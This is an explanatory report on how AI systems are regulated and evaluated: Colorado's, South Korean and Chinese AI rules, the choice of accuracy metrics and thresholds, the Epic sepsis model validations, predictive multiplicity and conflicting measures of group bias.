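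Records of how a tool performs in use can matter as much as those from before the sale. Medicare is running a pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of the pilot through a lawsuit. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. Some of these may have been doubtful cases that the AI was right to pass on, so they were not necessarily all errors, but outsiders could not have raised the question without the records.

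### Colorado's narrower law

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to write an annual impact assessment, including the system's known limitations and the metrics they used to evaluate its performance. An employer using AI to screen CVs would have needed figures like the ones in the worked example, or a good explanation for not having them.

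The law never took effect, and as of early December 2026 its replacement is not yet in force. The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the original law was due to start. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about people. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, although the law firm warned that a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, might delay it.

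The new law drops the annual impact assessments and the duty of care, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that companies no longer have a duty under the law to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Companies that build or deploy these tools must still keep records and make disclosures, and the state attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. Affected people get more information about the tool's part in a decision, but the law no longer requires companies to check whether their tools treat groups differently. Ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies, but an applicant who suspects a screening tool of bias will be less likely to find a test result to support a complaint.

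Much will depend on what counts as material influence. A screener that rejects people outright surely qualifies, but one that only decides which CVs a recruiter reads first may not, even if the recruiter stops after the first fifty. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* notes that the attorney general must adopt rules clarifying the disclosure duties by the day the law takes effect.

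Other local rules are narrower. New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools, and some states have laws on the most powerful general-purpose models.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's law and a decree that fills in its details have applied since 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Like the EU Act, the law puts the heaviest duties on AI in sensitive uses, which it calls high-impact AI. These uses include hiring and loan decisions, medical devices and energy supply.

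According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the businesses that supply such systems must have a plan for protecting users and a way for people to supervise and intervene, and must document what they did to make the system safe and trustworthy. They must also "make efforts" to assess the effects on fundamental rights, which is weaker than a duty to assess them. The law does not require the metrics, group-by-group accuracy figures and signed test reports listed in Annex IV of the EU Act, so a company could document its safety measures thoroughly without reporting how often its system is wrong.

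The law excludes users, whom the Korean law firm Shin & Kim describes as those who receive AI products or services. An employer that buys a CV screener for its own hiring is probably a user. If so, the duties stay with the supplier, who knows the software well but won't see what happens when the employer uses it to hire warehouse staff.

The one prominent number in the Korean rules is a training threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Systems at or above it count as high-performance AI, and their developers have extra safety duties, including a risk management plan. The threshold does not set how well the models must perform. The science ministry presents these duties as a world first, according to Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

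The ministry oversees the law. Employment lawyers at Littler expect the government to phase in enforcement, so companies may not learn for some time how much detail their documents need.

### China's question banks

China's standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means it is recommended rather than mandatory. But the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) states that the standard is mainly for services that can shape public opinion and is meant to support their filing and registration with the authorities. A company that wants approval for a chatbot therefore has a strong reason to follow it.

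An appendix to the standard lists 31 risks. Eight are what it calls violations of socialist core values, such as inciting subversion of the state, promoting terrorism or spreading harmful false information. Nine are kinds of discriminatory content, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of individual rights such as privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, concern services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information.

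The provider writes a bank of test questions covering all 31 risks, and testers check whether the model's answers contain any of them. It also writes two smaller banks, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The second of these includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, presumably because a cautious provider would otherwise make its model refuse anything political. The standard also sets figures for the training data:

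| What is tested | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, checked by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Answers, checked by software | The same 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | Model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | Model refuses at most 5% |
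| Training data, checked by people | None | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | None | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The two refusal tests measure recall and the false positive rate under other names. A provider cannot pass both by making its model refuse everything, because that model would score 100% on the first test but fail the second.

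Of the pass levels in the table, only the 90% requirement for answers is in the main text. The others, along with the test methods, are in an appendix marked "for reference". The standard sets no figure for accuracy. Providers must use technical measures to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", and the assessor checks that their plans contain such measures. The Chinese standard therefore leaves more to the provider on accuracy than the EU Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report a figure.

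The standard also requires providers to arrange new internal safety assessments after important model updates. It is unclear how strictly officials enforce these requirements. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, doubts that officials can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

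### What a fixed pass rate gains and loses

With a fixed pass rate, everyone knows in advance what is enough. A Chinese provider knows before it files that 91% passes and 89% fails, while a European provider with 70% recall for group B doesn't know whether an inspector will accept its reasons. The provider also cannot lower the threshold after a disappointing test. Checking is easier too, because an official can draw 1,000 questions and count the answers that pass. A sample of that size estimates the pass rate to within about two percentage points, which is far more precise than an estimate of recall from the 30 qualified people in group B.

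The results are less certain than they look because the provider writes the questions. Two services that both score 92% may have taken tests of very different difficulty. The minimums for the 31 risks add up to only 1,130 questions, so the provider can use the other 870 on risks its model handles well. The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training and then retesting it. Its instructions for building the banks don't require different questions for the final test, so a provider could train its model on the test questions.

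An overall rate can also hide complete failure on a single risk. The standard requires at least 50 questions on each kind of discrimination. If a provider's bank has 2,000 questions, with 50 each on gender, age and health, a model could give discriminatory answers to all 150, answer the rest safely, and still score about 92.5%. A separate minimum score for each risk would prevent this, but would need more questions to be reliable.

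The larger problem is that the scores don't show how much harm a model does in practice. The questions are meant to provoke bad answers, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that one answer in ten is harmful in ordinary use, where few people ask such things. The test also measures what a model writes, not how that affects people. A language model that scored CVs could phrase every assessment politely, pass the tests for gender and age discrimination, and still miss 30% of the qualified people in group B. The standard covers services to the public, so it probably excludes an employer's private screener, but the same weakness would affect a public chatbot that people ask to compare job candidates.

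A regulator could try to fix this by setting a pass rate for recall in hiring, but it would have to decide who counts as qualified, which differs between nurses and warehouse managers. The Chinese approach is easier to apply to content because the state has already decided what content it does not want any service to produce.

### Two designs

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 | Who writes the record | What it covers | Who reads it | Required level |
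|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, medical devices | Guidance on submissions in draft; guidance on change plans final | Manufacturer | Performance overall and by subgroup; planned changes | FDA reviewers; the public, in summary | None in general; comparison with an existing device in a 510(k) |
| US bank supervisors | New guidance since April 2026, not enforceable | Bank and its validators | Soundness of design, performance in use | Bank managers, examiners | None |
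| US hospital software | Ends on 28 December 2026 | Software developer | Validity, fairness, risks, training data | Hospitals and clinicians | None |
| Colorado | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Developers and deployers | Use of automated tools in decisions | Affected people, attorney general | None |
| South Korea | In force | Suppliers of AI products and services | Safety measures, human oversight | Science ministry | None |
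| China, generative AI | In force, recommended | Service provider | Harmful content, refusals, training data | Authorities, outside evaluators | 90% safe answers; refusal rates of at least 95% and at most 5% |

Under most of these rules, as under the EU Act, the provider chooses its own measure and is expected to justify the choice. This suits systems as different as tumour detectors and credit models, but it only works if somebody competent reads the justification and can act on it. The FDA has reviewers who can refuse permission to sell. Banks have validators, though the 2026 guidance weakened their position. Hospital committees have had the 31 facts, but from late December they will have only the information they can negotiate.

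The Chinese standard prescribes a test, so officials do not have to judge whether 90% is the right level or whether harmful content is the right thing to measure. If either was chosen badly, every provider will work towards the wrong target.

Regulators can also combine the two approaches. Under an FDA change plan, the manufacturer chooses the measure and must then meet a value agreed in advance. For CV screeners, an authority could require every provider to report recall by group on the same secret set of applications for a few common jobs, without setting a pass level. An inspector could then compare screeners, though providers would still have to defend their results for other jobs.

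## Accuracy: choosing a measure, a test set and a threshold

The AI Act uses "accuracy" broadly, to mean how well a system does its job, and the share of correct answers, 87% for the CV screener, is only one measure of that. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, points out that accuracy in this sense could also cover the speed or completeness of a system's answers, and suggests counting only what is relevant to the risks. A slow answer can cause a crash in a connected car, but it does little harm in a screener that can process applications overnight.

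A provider therefore has to decide what counts as good performance before measuring it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues break this decision into four choices: which metrics to use, how to combine them, how to measure them, and what score is enough.

### Which mistakes count

The running example is software that checks photographs of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A news report credited one such app with "99.8% accuracy". If 10,000 people used an app and 20 of them had melanoma (invented figures), an app that told everyone they were healthy would also be 99.8% accurate, because it would be right 9,980 times, but it would miss every cancer.

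The news report's headline linked the figure to ruling out cancer, so it is probably the share of all-clears that were correct. The useless app would also score 99.8% on that measure. The figure would be much more impressive if doctors had referred the people tested for suspicious moles, because melanoma is far more common among such patients. Readers can't judge the app without knowing how many of the people tested had melanoma.

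Accuracy also counts both kinds of mistake equally. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary examination and some weeks of worry, whereas a missed melanoma can leave a patient untreated. Fraud detection and predictions of reoffending also involve rare cases and mistakes of unequal severity.

The CV screener has a milder version of the problem, since recommending nobody would already be 80% accurate. Like most such systems, it gives each case a score, and the provider chooses the cut-off above which it recommends the applicant. Suppose that with a lower cut-off it recommends 340 applicants, 180 qualified and 160 unqualified. It would then miss 20 qualified applicants instead of 40, but recommend 70 more unqualified ones. Its accuracy would fall from 87% to 82%, so a provider that judged by accuracy would keep the higher cut-off.

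The result changes if missing a qualified candidate is five times as bad as recommending an unqualified one. The weighted total of errors is then 90 + 5 × 40 = 290 for the strict setting and 160 + 5 × 20 = 260 for the lenient one, so the lenient one is better. The two settings tie when a missed candidate counts 3.5 times as much as a wrong recommendation, because the lenient setting makes 70 more wrong recommendations and 20 fewer misses. A provider that chooses the strict setting implicitly gives a missed candidate less than 3.5 times the weight of a wrong recommendation.

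The same reasoning gives the best cut-off. If an applicant has a probability p of being qualified, the expected loss is 1 − p from recommending them and 5p from passing them over. Recommending is the better choice when 5p is greater than 1 − p, so the cut-off is one in six, or about 17%. If the two errors were equally serious, it would be 50%. These cut-offs are only right if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 17% of the people with a score of 17% are qualified, and the provider has to test that separately.

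No experiment would show whether five is the right weight. The employer pays for the wasted interviews, while the applicant loses the chance of a job. Providers sell to employers, so they have a commercial reason to set the weight low. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about medical systems. Using any such weight there assumes that one can trade a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service, and some ethicists reject that assumption. But every cut-off implies some weight, even if the provider refuses to name one.

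### One score or several

Providers usually calculate several metrics and often want a single number that combines them. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of negative cases the system gets right. It would give the useless melanoma app 50%, no better than tossing a coin. The F1 score combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both are high. The more general F-beta score gives more weight to recall when its adjustable parameter β is above 1.

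| Measure | Strict setting | Lenient setting | Better setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87% | 82% | Strict |
| Precision | 64% | 53% | Strict |
| Recall | 80% | 90% | Lenient |
| Balanced accuracy | 84.4% | 85.0% | Lenient |
| F1 score | 0.71 | 0.67 | Strict |
| F-beta score with β = 2 | 0.76 | 0.79 | Lenient |
| Cost if a miss counts five times | 290 | 260 | Lenient |

A provider that wanted to sell either setting could find a respectable metric to support it. The F-beta score makes the underlying judgement particularly hard to see. Setting β = 2 makes a missed candidate weigh four times as much as a wrong recommendation, because the formula squares β, although people usually describe it as giving recall twice the importance of precision. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that an outsider would struggle to work out the values behind such a score. A plain weighted sum, like the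 cost in the last row, is easier to check.

Reporting recall and precision separately is clearer still, and it lets an employer apply its own weights. Annex IV of the Act requires separate accuracy figures for relevant groups of people but does not explicitly require separate figures for different metrics, so a provider could report an F1 score alone if it could justify doing so. A provider that reports recall and precision separately must also decide how high each figure has to be.

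### How much of a score is luck

A different 1,000 applicants would have produced a slightly different result. If the test set is a random sample of the people the system will meet, a standard formula shows roughly how much a proportion varies by chance. For a measured proportion p based on n cases, the 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For the screener's accuracy, p is 0.87 and n is 1,000, which gives 87% plus or minus 2.1 percentage points. Recall depends only on the 200 qualified applicants, so its interval is much wider, at 80% plus or minus 5.5 points, or roughly 74% to 86%. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it would take 800 qualified applicants, and the panel of recruiters would have to read about 4,000 applications to find them. Rare conditions require much larger test sets. At a rate of 20 melanomas per 10,000 people, a test set with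 200 melanomas would need 100,000 people.

The formula is unreliable for small groups and for proportions close to 0% or 100%, and it doesn't apply directly to an F1 score. Developers often use bootstrapping instead. They draw 1,000 applicants at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and calculate the metric. They do this perhaps a thousand times, and the spread of the results approximates the uncertainty.

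Either method measures only the uncertainty from random sampling. If the test applicants differ systematically from the people who will apply in practice, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate for the wrong population.

### The wrong cases in the test set

Dividing the data at random does not always keep the test set separate from the training data. A melanoma dataset may hold several photographs of the same patient. If some land in the training data and others in the test set, the model can do well partly by recognising that patient's skin. When information about the test cases gets into training like this, it is called leakage. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest dividing the data by patient, which gives a better idea of how the model will do with new patients. A recruitment dataset can have the same fault when one person applies for several jobs with almost identical CVs.

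The test cases must also resemble the ones the system will handle. A different share of positive cases can be enough to change the results substantially. Suppose an employer uses the strict screener for a popular job for which only 50 of 1,000 applicants are qualified. If recall and the false positive rate stay the same, the screener recommends 40 qualified people and about 107 unqualified ones. Its precision falls from 64% in the provider's test to 27%, but its accuracy rises slightly to 88%, so an employer who had read only the accuracy figure would not expect most of the recommended applicants to be unqualified.

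Developers commonly use stratified sampling to give a test set the same proportions of groups, such as men and women, as the full dataset. This becomes difficult with several characteristics at once. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and two outcomes make 80 combinations, so a test set of 1,000 people has an average of only 12.5 in each. Developers therefore often match each characteristic separately. The test set may then have the right number of women and the right number of Black applicants but very few Black women, so a serious failure in that group could go unnoticed.

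Some important differences are less obvious, such as the device used to photograph a mole. So if a technical file describes a test set only as "representative", readers should ask which characteristics the developers checked.

### Mistakes in the reference answers

So far the panel's judgements about who is qualified have counted as the truth. Suppose instead that the panel misjudges 5% of the 200 applicants who are really qualified and 5% of the 800 who are not. It marks 10 qualified people as unqualified and 40 unqualified people as qualified. A perfect screener, which recommended exactly the 200 qualified people, would appear to be 95% accurate. Its recall would appear to be only 83%, because it would find 190 of the 230 people the panel called qualified, and testing more applicants would not correct either figure.

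Mistakes in the test's answers can also inflate a score. If a screener has learned the same recruiters' errors, the test counts those errors as correct. Something similar happened with one of the most widely used prediction models in American hospitals.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital records software, sold a model that calculated a sepsis risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals used it, although few outsiders had tested it.

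Researchers at the University of Michigan tested a sepsis prediction model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They looked back at 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults in the university's hospital system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. They compared these cases with the model's scores, counting a score of 6 or higher as an alert.

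The model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, and still missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. Its recall was 33% and its precision 12%. These counts give an accuracy of about 80%, compared with 93% for a model that never raised an alert. Recall matters more than accuracy here, but even by that standard the alerts added little, because they identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in good time.

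The study's main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUROC of 1. The model's AUROC was 0.63, with a confidence interval from 0.62 to 0.64. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83.

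The gap came largely from the reference answers, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model thus learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised, rather than the cases they miss, which are harder and more useful to catch. The original model even used antibiotics as an input, which came close to giving it the answer. The Michigan team used a stricter clinical definition and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted.

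Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, did not accuse the company of a miscalculation and said the disagreement was about definitions. If so, Epic's figure could be correct and still mislead a hospital that didn't know how the company had defined sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside validations, so the model did worse than guessing in at least one.

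Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four American health systems. It beat the first version on every metric at every site, and its AUROC was broadly in line with what Epic had reported. For a fair comparison, the researchers set the cut-off in each system so that recall was 60%:

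| Second version of the model | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off score for 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision at that cut-off | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The confidence intervals for AUROC extend only about 0.01 either side of the estimate, but AUROC differs between sites by up to 0.1, so a precise result from MetroHealth would have been a poor guide to performance in Michigan. The cut-offs vary even more, and a hospital in Michigan that copied Emory's cut-off of 37 would have missed far more than 40% of its cases.

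The last row concerns patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count available. The researchers excluded them because the model's scores are unreliable in that hour without one. This follows Epic's advice and is reasonable for judging the scores, but a hospital wants to know how many of all its sepsis patients the model will catch. If the excluded patients count as missed, recall in Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%.

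The reference answers are also imperfect. The definition of sepsis Wong and colleagues used requires that someone took a culture and gave antibiotics, so it leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated. The model was also alerting doctors during the study. An alert may prompt a doctor to order the tests and drugs that later count as evidence of sepsis, which would make the model look better than it is. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, which makes this effect less likely.

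Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided that problem by running the second version without showing clinicians its scores. They then compared the same scores for 198,494 hospital visits with three established definitions of sepsis. The definition common in research gave 5,832 sepsis cases and an AUROC of 0.89, the one used for reporting on hospital quality gave 2,366 cases and an AUROC of 0.94, and the one used for public health statistics gave 3,881 cases and an AUROC of 0.85.

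The model did best on the quality-reporting definition when measured by AUROC, but best on the research definition when measured by a precision-based metric. A provider's file should therefore state how the provider defined a positive case, who or what applied the definition, and when. For a CV screener, "qualified" could mean that a recruiter approved the CV, that the applicant was hired, or that the applicant was hired and doing well a year later. These definitions would probably give very different results.

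### How much is enough

The acceptable level of accuracy depends on what the system replaces or supports. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year, while everyone else sees a specialist only if a family doctor notices a suspicious mole. If software takes over the dermatologists' annual checks, it should do better than they do. If it only supports the family doctors, it could be useful with a lower score.

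Schnurr proposes a more general rule, that a high-risk system should be at least as accurate as the average person doing the same task, or as the usual non-AI technology if that is more accurate. The comparison should also include other AI systems, but only if their level of accuracy has been established for a reasonable time and is not exceptional, so that one outstanding product does not suddenly make all its rivals illegal. A system that met the rule would be presumed to comply. A provider whose system fell short could still sell it by showing that its benefits outweigh its risks. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank, in a project whose supporters included Amazon, Microsoft and two national regulators, though the views are Schnurr's own.

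The burden of proof is the most useful part of this proposal, because an inspector then knows who has to produce the evidence. The comparison is harder to apply. Suppose a provider asks recruiters who were not on the panel to screen the same 1,000 applications, and they find 75% of the qualified people with a precision of 70%. The screener has higher recall, at 80%, but lower precision, at 64%. The recall advantage is also uncertain, since the confidence interval for the screener's recall reaches down to about 74%. The provider should decide before the test whether the estimate or the bottom of the interval has to pass.

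Comparing a screener with recruiters is also somewhat circular when a panel of other recruiters supplied the right answers. The test measures how often each agrees with the panel, so it can't show that the screener is better than the panel at spotting good employees, even if it is.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two models can both be accurate enough to meet a requirement and still give the same person different results. If two screeners are each 87% accurate, each makes 130 mistakes per 1,000 applicants. If none of those mistakes overlap, the screeners disagree about 260 applicants, whose results depend on which of the two equally accurate models the provider happened to choose. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. It arises because small choices in development, such as the sample of training data or a random starting point, can lead to different models with similar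 scores.

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that providers should measure and disclose predictive multiplicity. Annex IV refers to accuracy for "specific persons or groups of persons", and they take "specific persons" to mean individuals. They acknowledge that the Act doesn't specify how to select those individuals, and that a provider often can't know whom its customers will assess. They therefore propose giving the deployer a tool that works for anyone being assessed.

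The provider first trains a Rashomon set, a collection of models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best one. For each person, the conflict ratio is the share of models that disagree with the majority. If 48 of 100 screening models recommend an applicant and 52 do not, the ratio is 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5. If all of them agree, it is 0. The provider can also report δ-ambiguity, the share of people whose conflict ratio is above a chosen level δ, such as 0.4.

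Finding every model of similar accuracy is usually impossible, so Frohnapfel and colleagues tested whether a small collection would do. In one experiment, they created artificial data in which half the cases had labels that were effectively coin tosses, so their true conflict ratio was 0.5. When they trained 10,000 models on the same data and varied only the settings, the models agreed far too often. When they trained each model on a different random resample of the data, 200 models were enough to come close to the true ratio. On a dataset about reoffending, 500 models gave conflicting predictions for 48% of people, compared with 52% for an exhaustive search that produced over two million models.

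For a CV screener, the provider could keep a few hundred alternative models and let the employer run each application through all of them. The researchers recommend that employers involve a person when the conflict ratio is high, rather than rely on the automated result alone. They accept that this goes beyond what the Act currently requires of deployers. It would still be a practical way to direct a recruiter's limited attention, since the overall accuracy figure does not show which applicants deserve a second look.

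How much conflict a provider finds depends heavily on the margin. In experiments on artificial data and on employment data from an American survey, Frohnapfel and colleagues included models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best. With that margin, a program that recommended nobody would count as comparable to the worked example's screener, because the program would be 80% accurate and the screener is 87% accurate. The researchers say that a provider can also require the models to match on other performance measures. For rare outcomes, a provider would have to do this. The technical documentation needs to state the margin with any conflict figure.

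A low conflict ratio is also weaker evidence than a high one because, as the researchers point out, the collection may have been too uniform to reveal a disagreement. Models that learned from the same biased hiring decisions could also all agree and be wrong. The main experiments used decision trees, which are quick to train, but few providers could afford to retrain a large language model 200 times.

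### Can an authority enforce "appropriate"?

Providers can be fined up to €15 million for breaching a requirement that gives no figure for accuracy. Schnurr warns that such ambiguity can lead to inconsistent practice, raise costs and discourage useful systems. It could also hurt applicants, because a provider with a weak screener can always argue that its accuracy is appropriate. EU product law is supposed to be precise enough for authorities to judge compliance even where no standard exists, and "appropriate" on its own barely meets that test.

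Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues reply that no fixed metric or threshold could suit every high-risk use, so the law has to be open-ended. Even so, an authority can review the provider's reasoning without knowing the right level of accuracy. It could reject a melanoma app whose file reported only 99.8% accuracy, because an app that told every user they had no melanoma would be just as accurate. It could ask a provider that chose the strict screener why one missed candidate should count for less than 3.5 wrong recommendations. It could also check whether the same patients appear in the training and test data, or whether the provider chose its definition of a positive case after seeing the results.

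This kind of review works well against careless or dishonest choices, but less well when two careful providers disagree. If one gives a missed candidate a weight of three, the other gives it a weight of five, and both explain why, an authority has little basis for preferring either. Applicants will then get different treatment depending on which product an employer bought. A provider can also hide a poor choice in a long justification.

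Schnurr proposes standards for particular areas of use, with agreed metrics, test procedures and perhaps shared test sets. For recruitment, such a standard could define "qualified" for common jobs and require every provider to state how heavily it weighs a missed candidate. The accuracy standard now in preparation is unlikely to go that far. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, its requirements and guidance will not be specific to any sector. The German standards body DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists the standard as a separate project that began on 4 August 2026, after earlier plans to cover accuracy and robustness together.

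## Bias: what the measures mean and why they conflict

An accuracy figure measures how often a system is wrong, but not whom its mistakes affect. Bias concerns differences between groups, such as the screener's lower recall for group B. The word has several meanings, so a technical file can mislead a reader who assumes a different one from the writer.

### Three senses of the word

For a statistician, data are biased if they push an estimate away from the truth in a consistent direction. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report from two international standards organisations, treats this statistical bias as one kind of bias in data. Developers of machine-learning systems more often use "bias" to mean that a system works less well for one group than for another.

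Lawyers use "bias" to mean unlawful discrimination. In EU law, discrimination is direct if someone is treated worse because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. It is indirect if a seemingly neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage and whoever applies the rule can't justify it.

Each of these can occur without the others. For example, a test set with too large a share of qualified people is statistically biased because it overstates precision, but it can overstate it equally for every group.

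A screener can perform unequally across groups even when its data is representative and the recruiters' answers are correct. For example, it may find a smaller share of qualified career changers than of other qualified applicants because career changers' CVs contain less evidence of relevant experience. EU law doesn't protect career changers as such, though a lawyer would want to know whether most of them are women or over 50.

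Finally, an employer can discriminate even when using a system that is equally accurate for everyone. For example, software might predict equally well for women and men which applicants will take a long leave next year. It would correctly predict that pregnant applicants are likely to take leave and mark them down, and an employer that rejected them for that reason would be discriminating directly on grounds of sex.

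The AI Act covers only some biases. According to the preamble to the 2026 amendment, providers of high-risk systems must deal with those likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. *Algorithmic bias risk management* (2025) defines bias much more widely, as any systematic difference in how a system processes some people or things. Under that definition, a screening system that prefers nurses for nursing jobs is biased, even though nobody would want to correct it. "Fairness" is no clearer as a legal term, according to the abstract of a paper by Davis and Schwemer on four EU laws that govern AI (Legal Theory Blog, *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law*, 2026).

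Accurate prediction can conflict with lawful treatment, as a dispute about job advertisements on Facebook shows. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that in France, Facebook showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and advertisements for mechanics to women 6% of the time, although the listings did not target either sex. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and France's equality regulator both found discrimination in 2025. Meta, Facebook's owner, rejected the French decision. It had argued that its algorithms try to reach the people most interested, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine. Meta may be right about who clicks, but a prediction that is correct about women in general can still keep a job advertisement from a woman who wants to be a mechanic.

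### Four ways to compare two groups

Researchers have proposed many measures of bias between groups, but most disputes involve only four. Each requires a different rate to be equal across groups. Napolitano gives their usual names, shown in brackets below.

| Measure | Question | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (demographic parity) | What share of all applicants does the screener recommend? | 215 of 800, or 26.9% | 35 of 200, or 17.5% |
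| Recall (equal opportunity) | What share of qualified applicants does it recommend? | 139 of 170, or 81.8% | 21 of 30, or 70.0% |
| False positive rate (predictive equality) | What share of unqualified applicants does it recommend? | 76 of 630, or 12.1% | 14 of 170, or 8.2% |
| Precision (predictive parity) | What share of its recommendations are qualified? | 139 of 215, or 64.7% | 21 of 35, or 60.0% |

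The selection rate is the only one of these measures that can be calculated without knowing who is qualified, so it suits cases like Facebook's, where no panel has decided who should have seen each advertisement. Dividing 17.5% by 26.9% gives an impact ratio of 0.65, the kind of figure found in New York City's audits of hiring tools.

Group B has the lower figure on all four measures, but whether a lower false positive rate is a disadvantage depends on what the system is used for. In hiring, a false positive is an unqualified person who gets an interview, so unqualified people in group A have a better chance of one than those in group B. In fraud detection, a false positive is an innocent person who gets investigated, so the group with the higher rate is worse off.

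The four measures also don't measure how good the results are. The provider could close the gap in recall by making the screener miss 20 more qualified people in group A, which would bring that group down to 119 of 170, or 70%. The groups would then have equal recall, but nobody in group B would be better off. Reporting only the gap would make this look like a complete success, so the file should also give the rates for each group.

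### Why the measures cannot all match

Arithmetic usually prevents a provider from making the groups match on every measure by improving its screener. For a given group, let p be the share that is qualified, TPR (true positive rate) the screener's recall, PPV (positive predictive value) its precision and FPR its false positive rate.

Among N applicants, pN are qualified and the screener finds TPR × pN of them. These true positives make up a share PPV of its recommendations, so every true positive comes with (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives on average. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N unqualified applicants gives the false positive rate:

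FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

For group B this is 0.176 × 0.667 × 0.70, or 8.2%, as in the table. The provider can try to improve recall and precision, but p depends on the applicants, and is 21.25% in group A and 15% in group B. If two groups have different values of p but the same precision and recall, the formula gives them different false positive rates.

Suppose the provider leaves group A's results alone and tries to match group B to them on two measures at a time:

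| Measures on which group B matches group A | Remaining measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall and precision | False positive rate | 12.1% | 7.9% |
| Recall and false positive rate | Precision | 64.7% | 54.5% |
| Precision and false positive rate | Recall | 81.8% | 125%, which is impossible |

The last row means that the provider can't match both precision and the false positive rate across the groups without making group A's results worse. Recall for group A could be at most about 65%, even if the screener found every qualified person in group B.

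The exception is a screener that never recommends an unqualified person. Its false positive rate is 0% and its precision 100% in both groups, and its recall can match as well. But if it misses some qualified people, the share of its rejections that are correct will differ between the groups, because group A has more qualified people to miss. All the error measures, including that one, can match only if prediction is perfect. Even then, selection rates would differ, because a perfect screener would recommend 21% of group A and 15% of group B.

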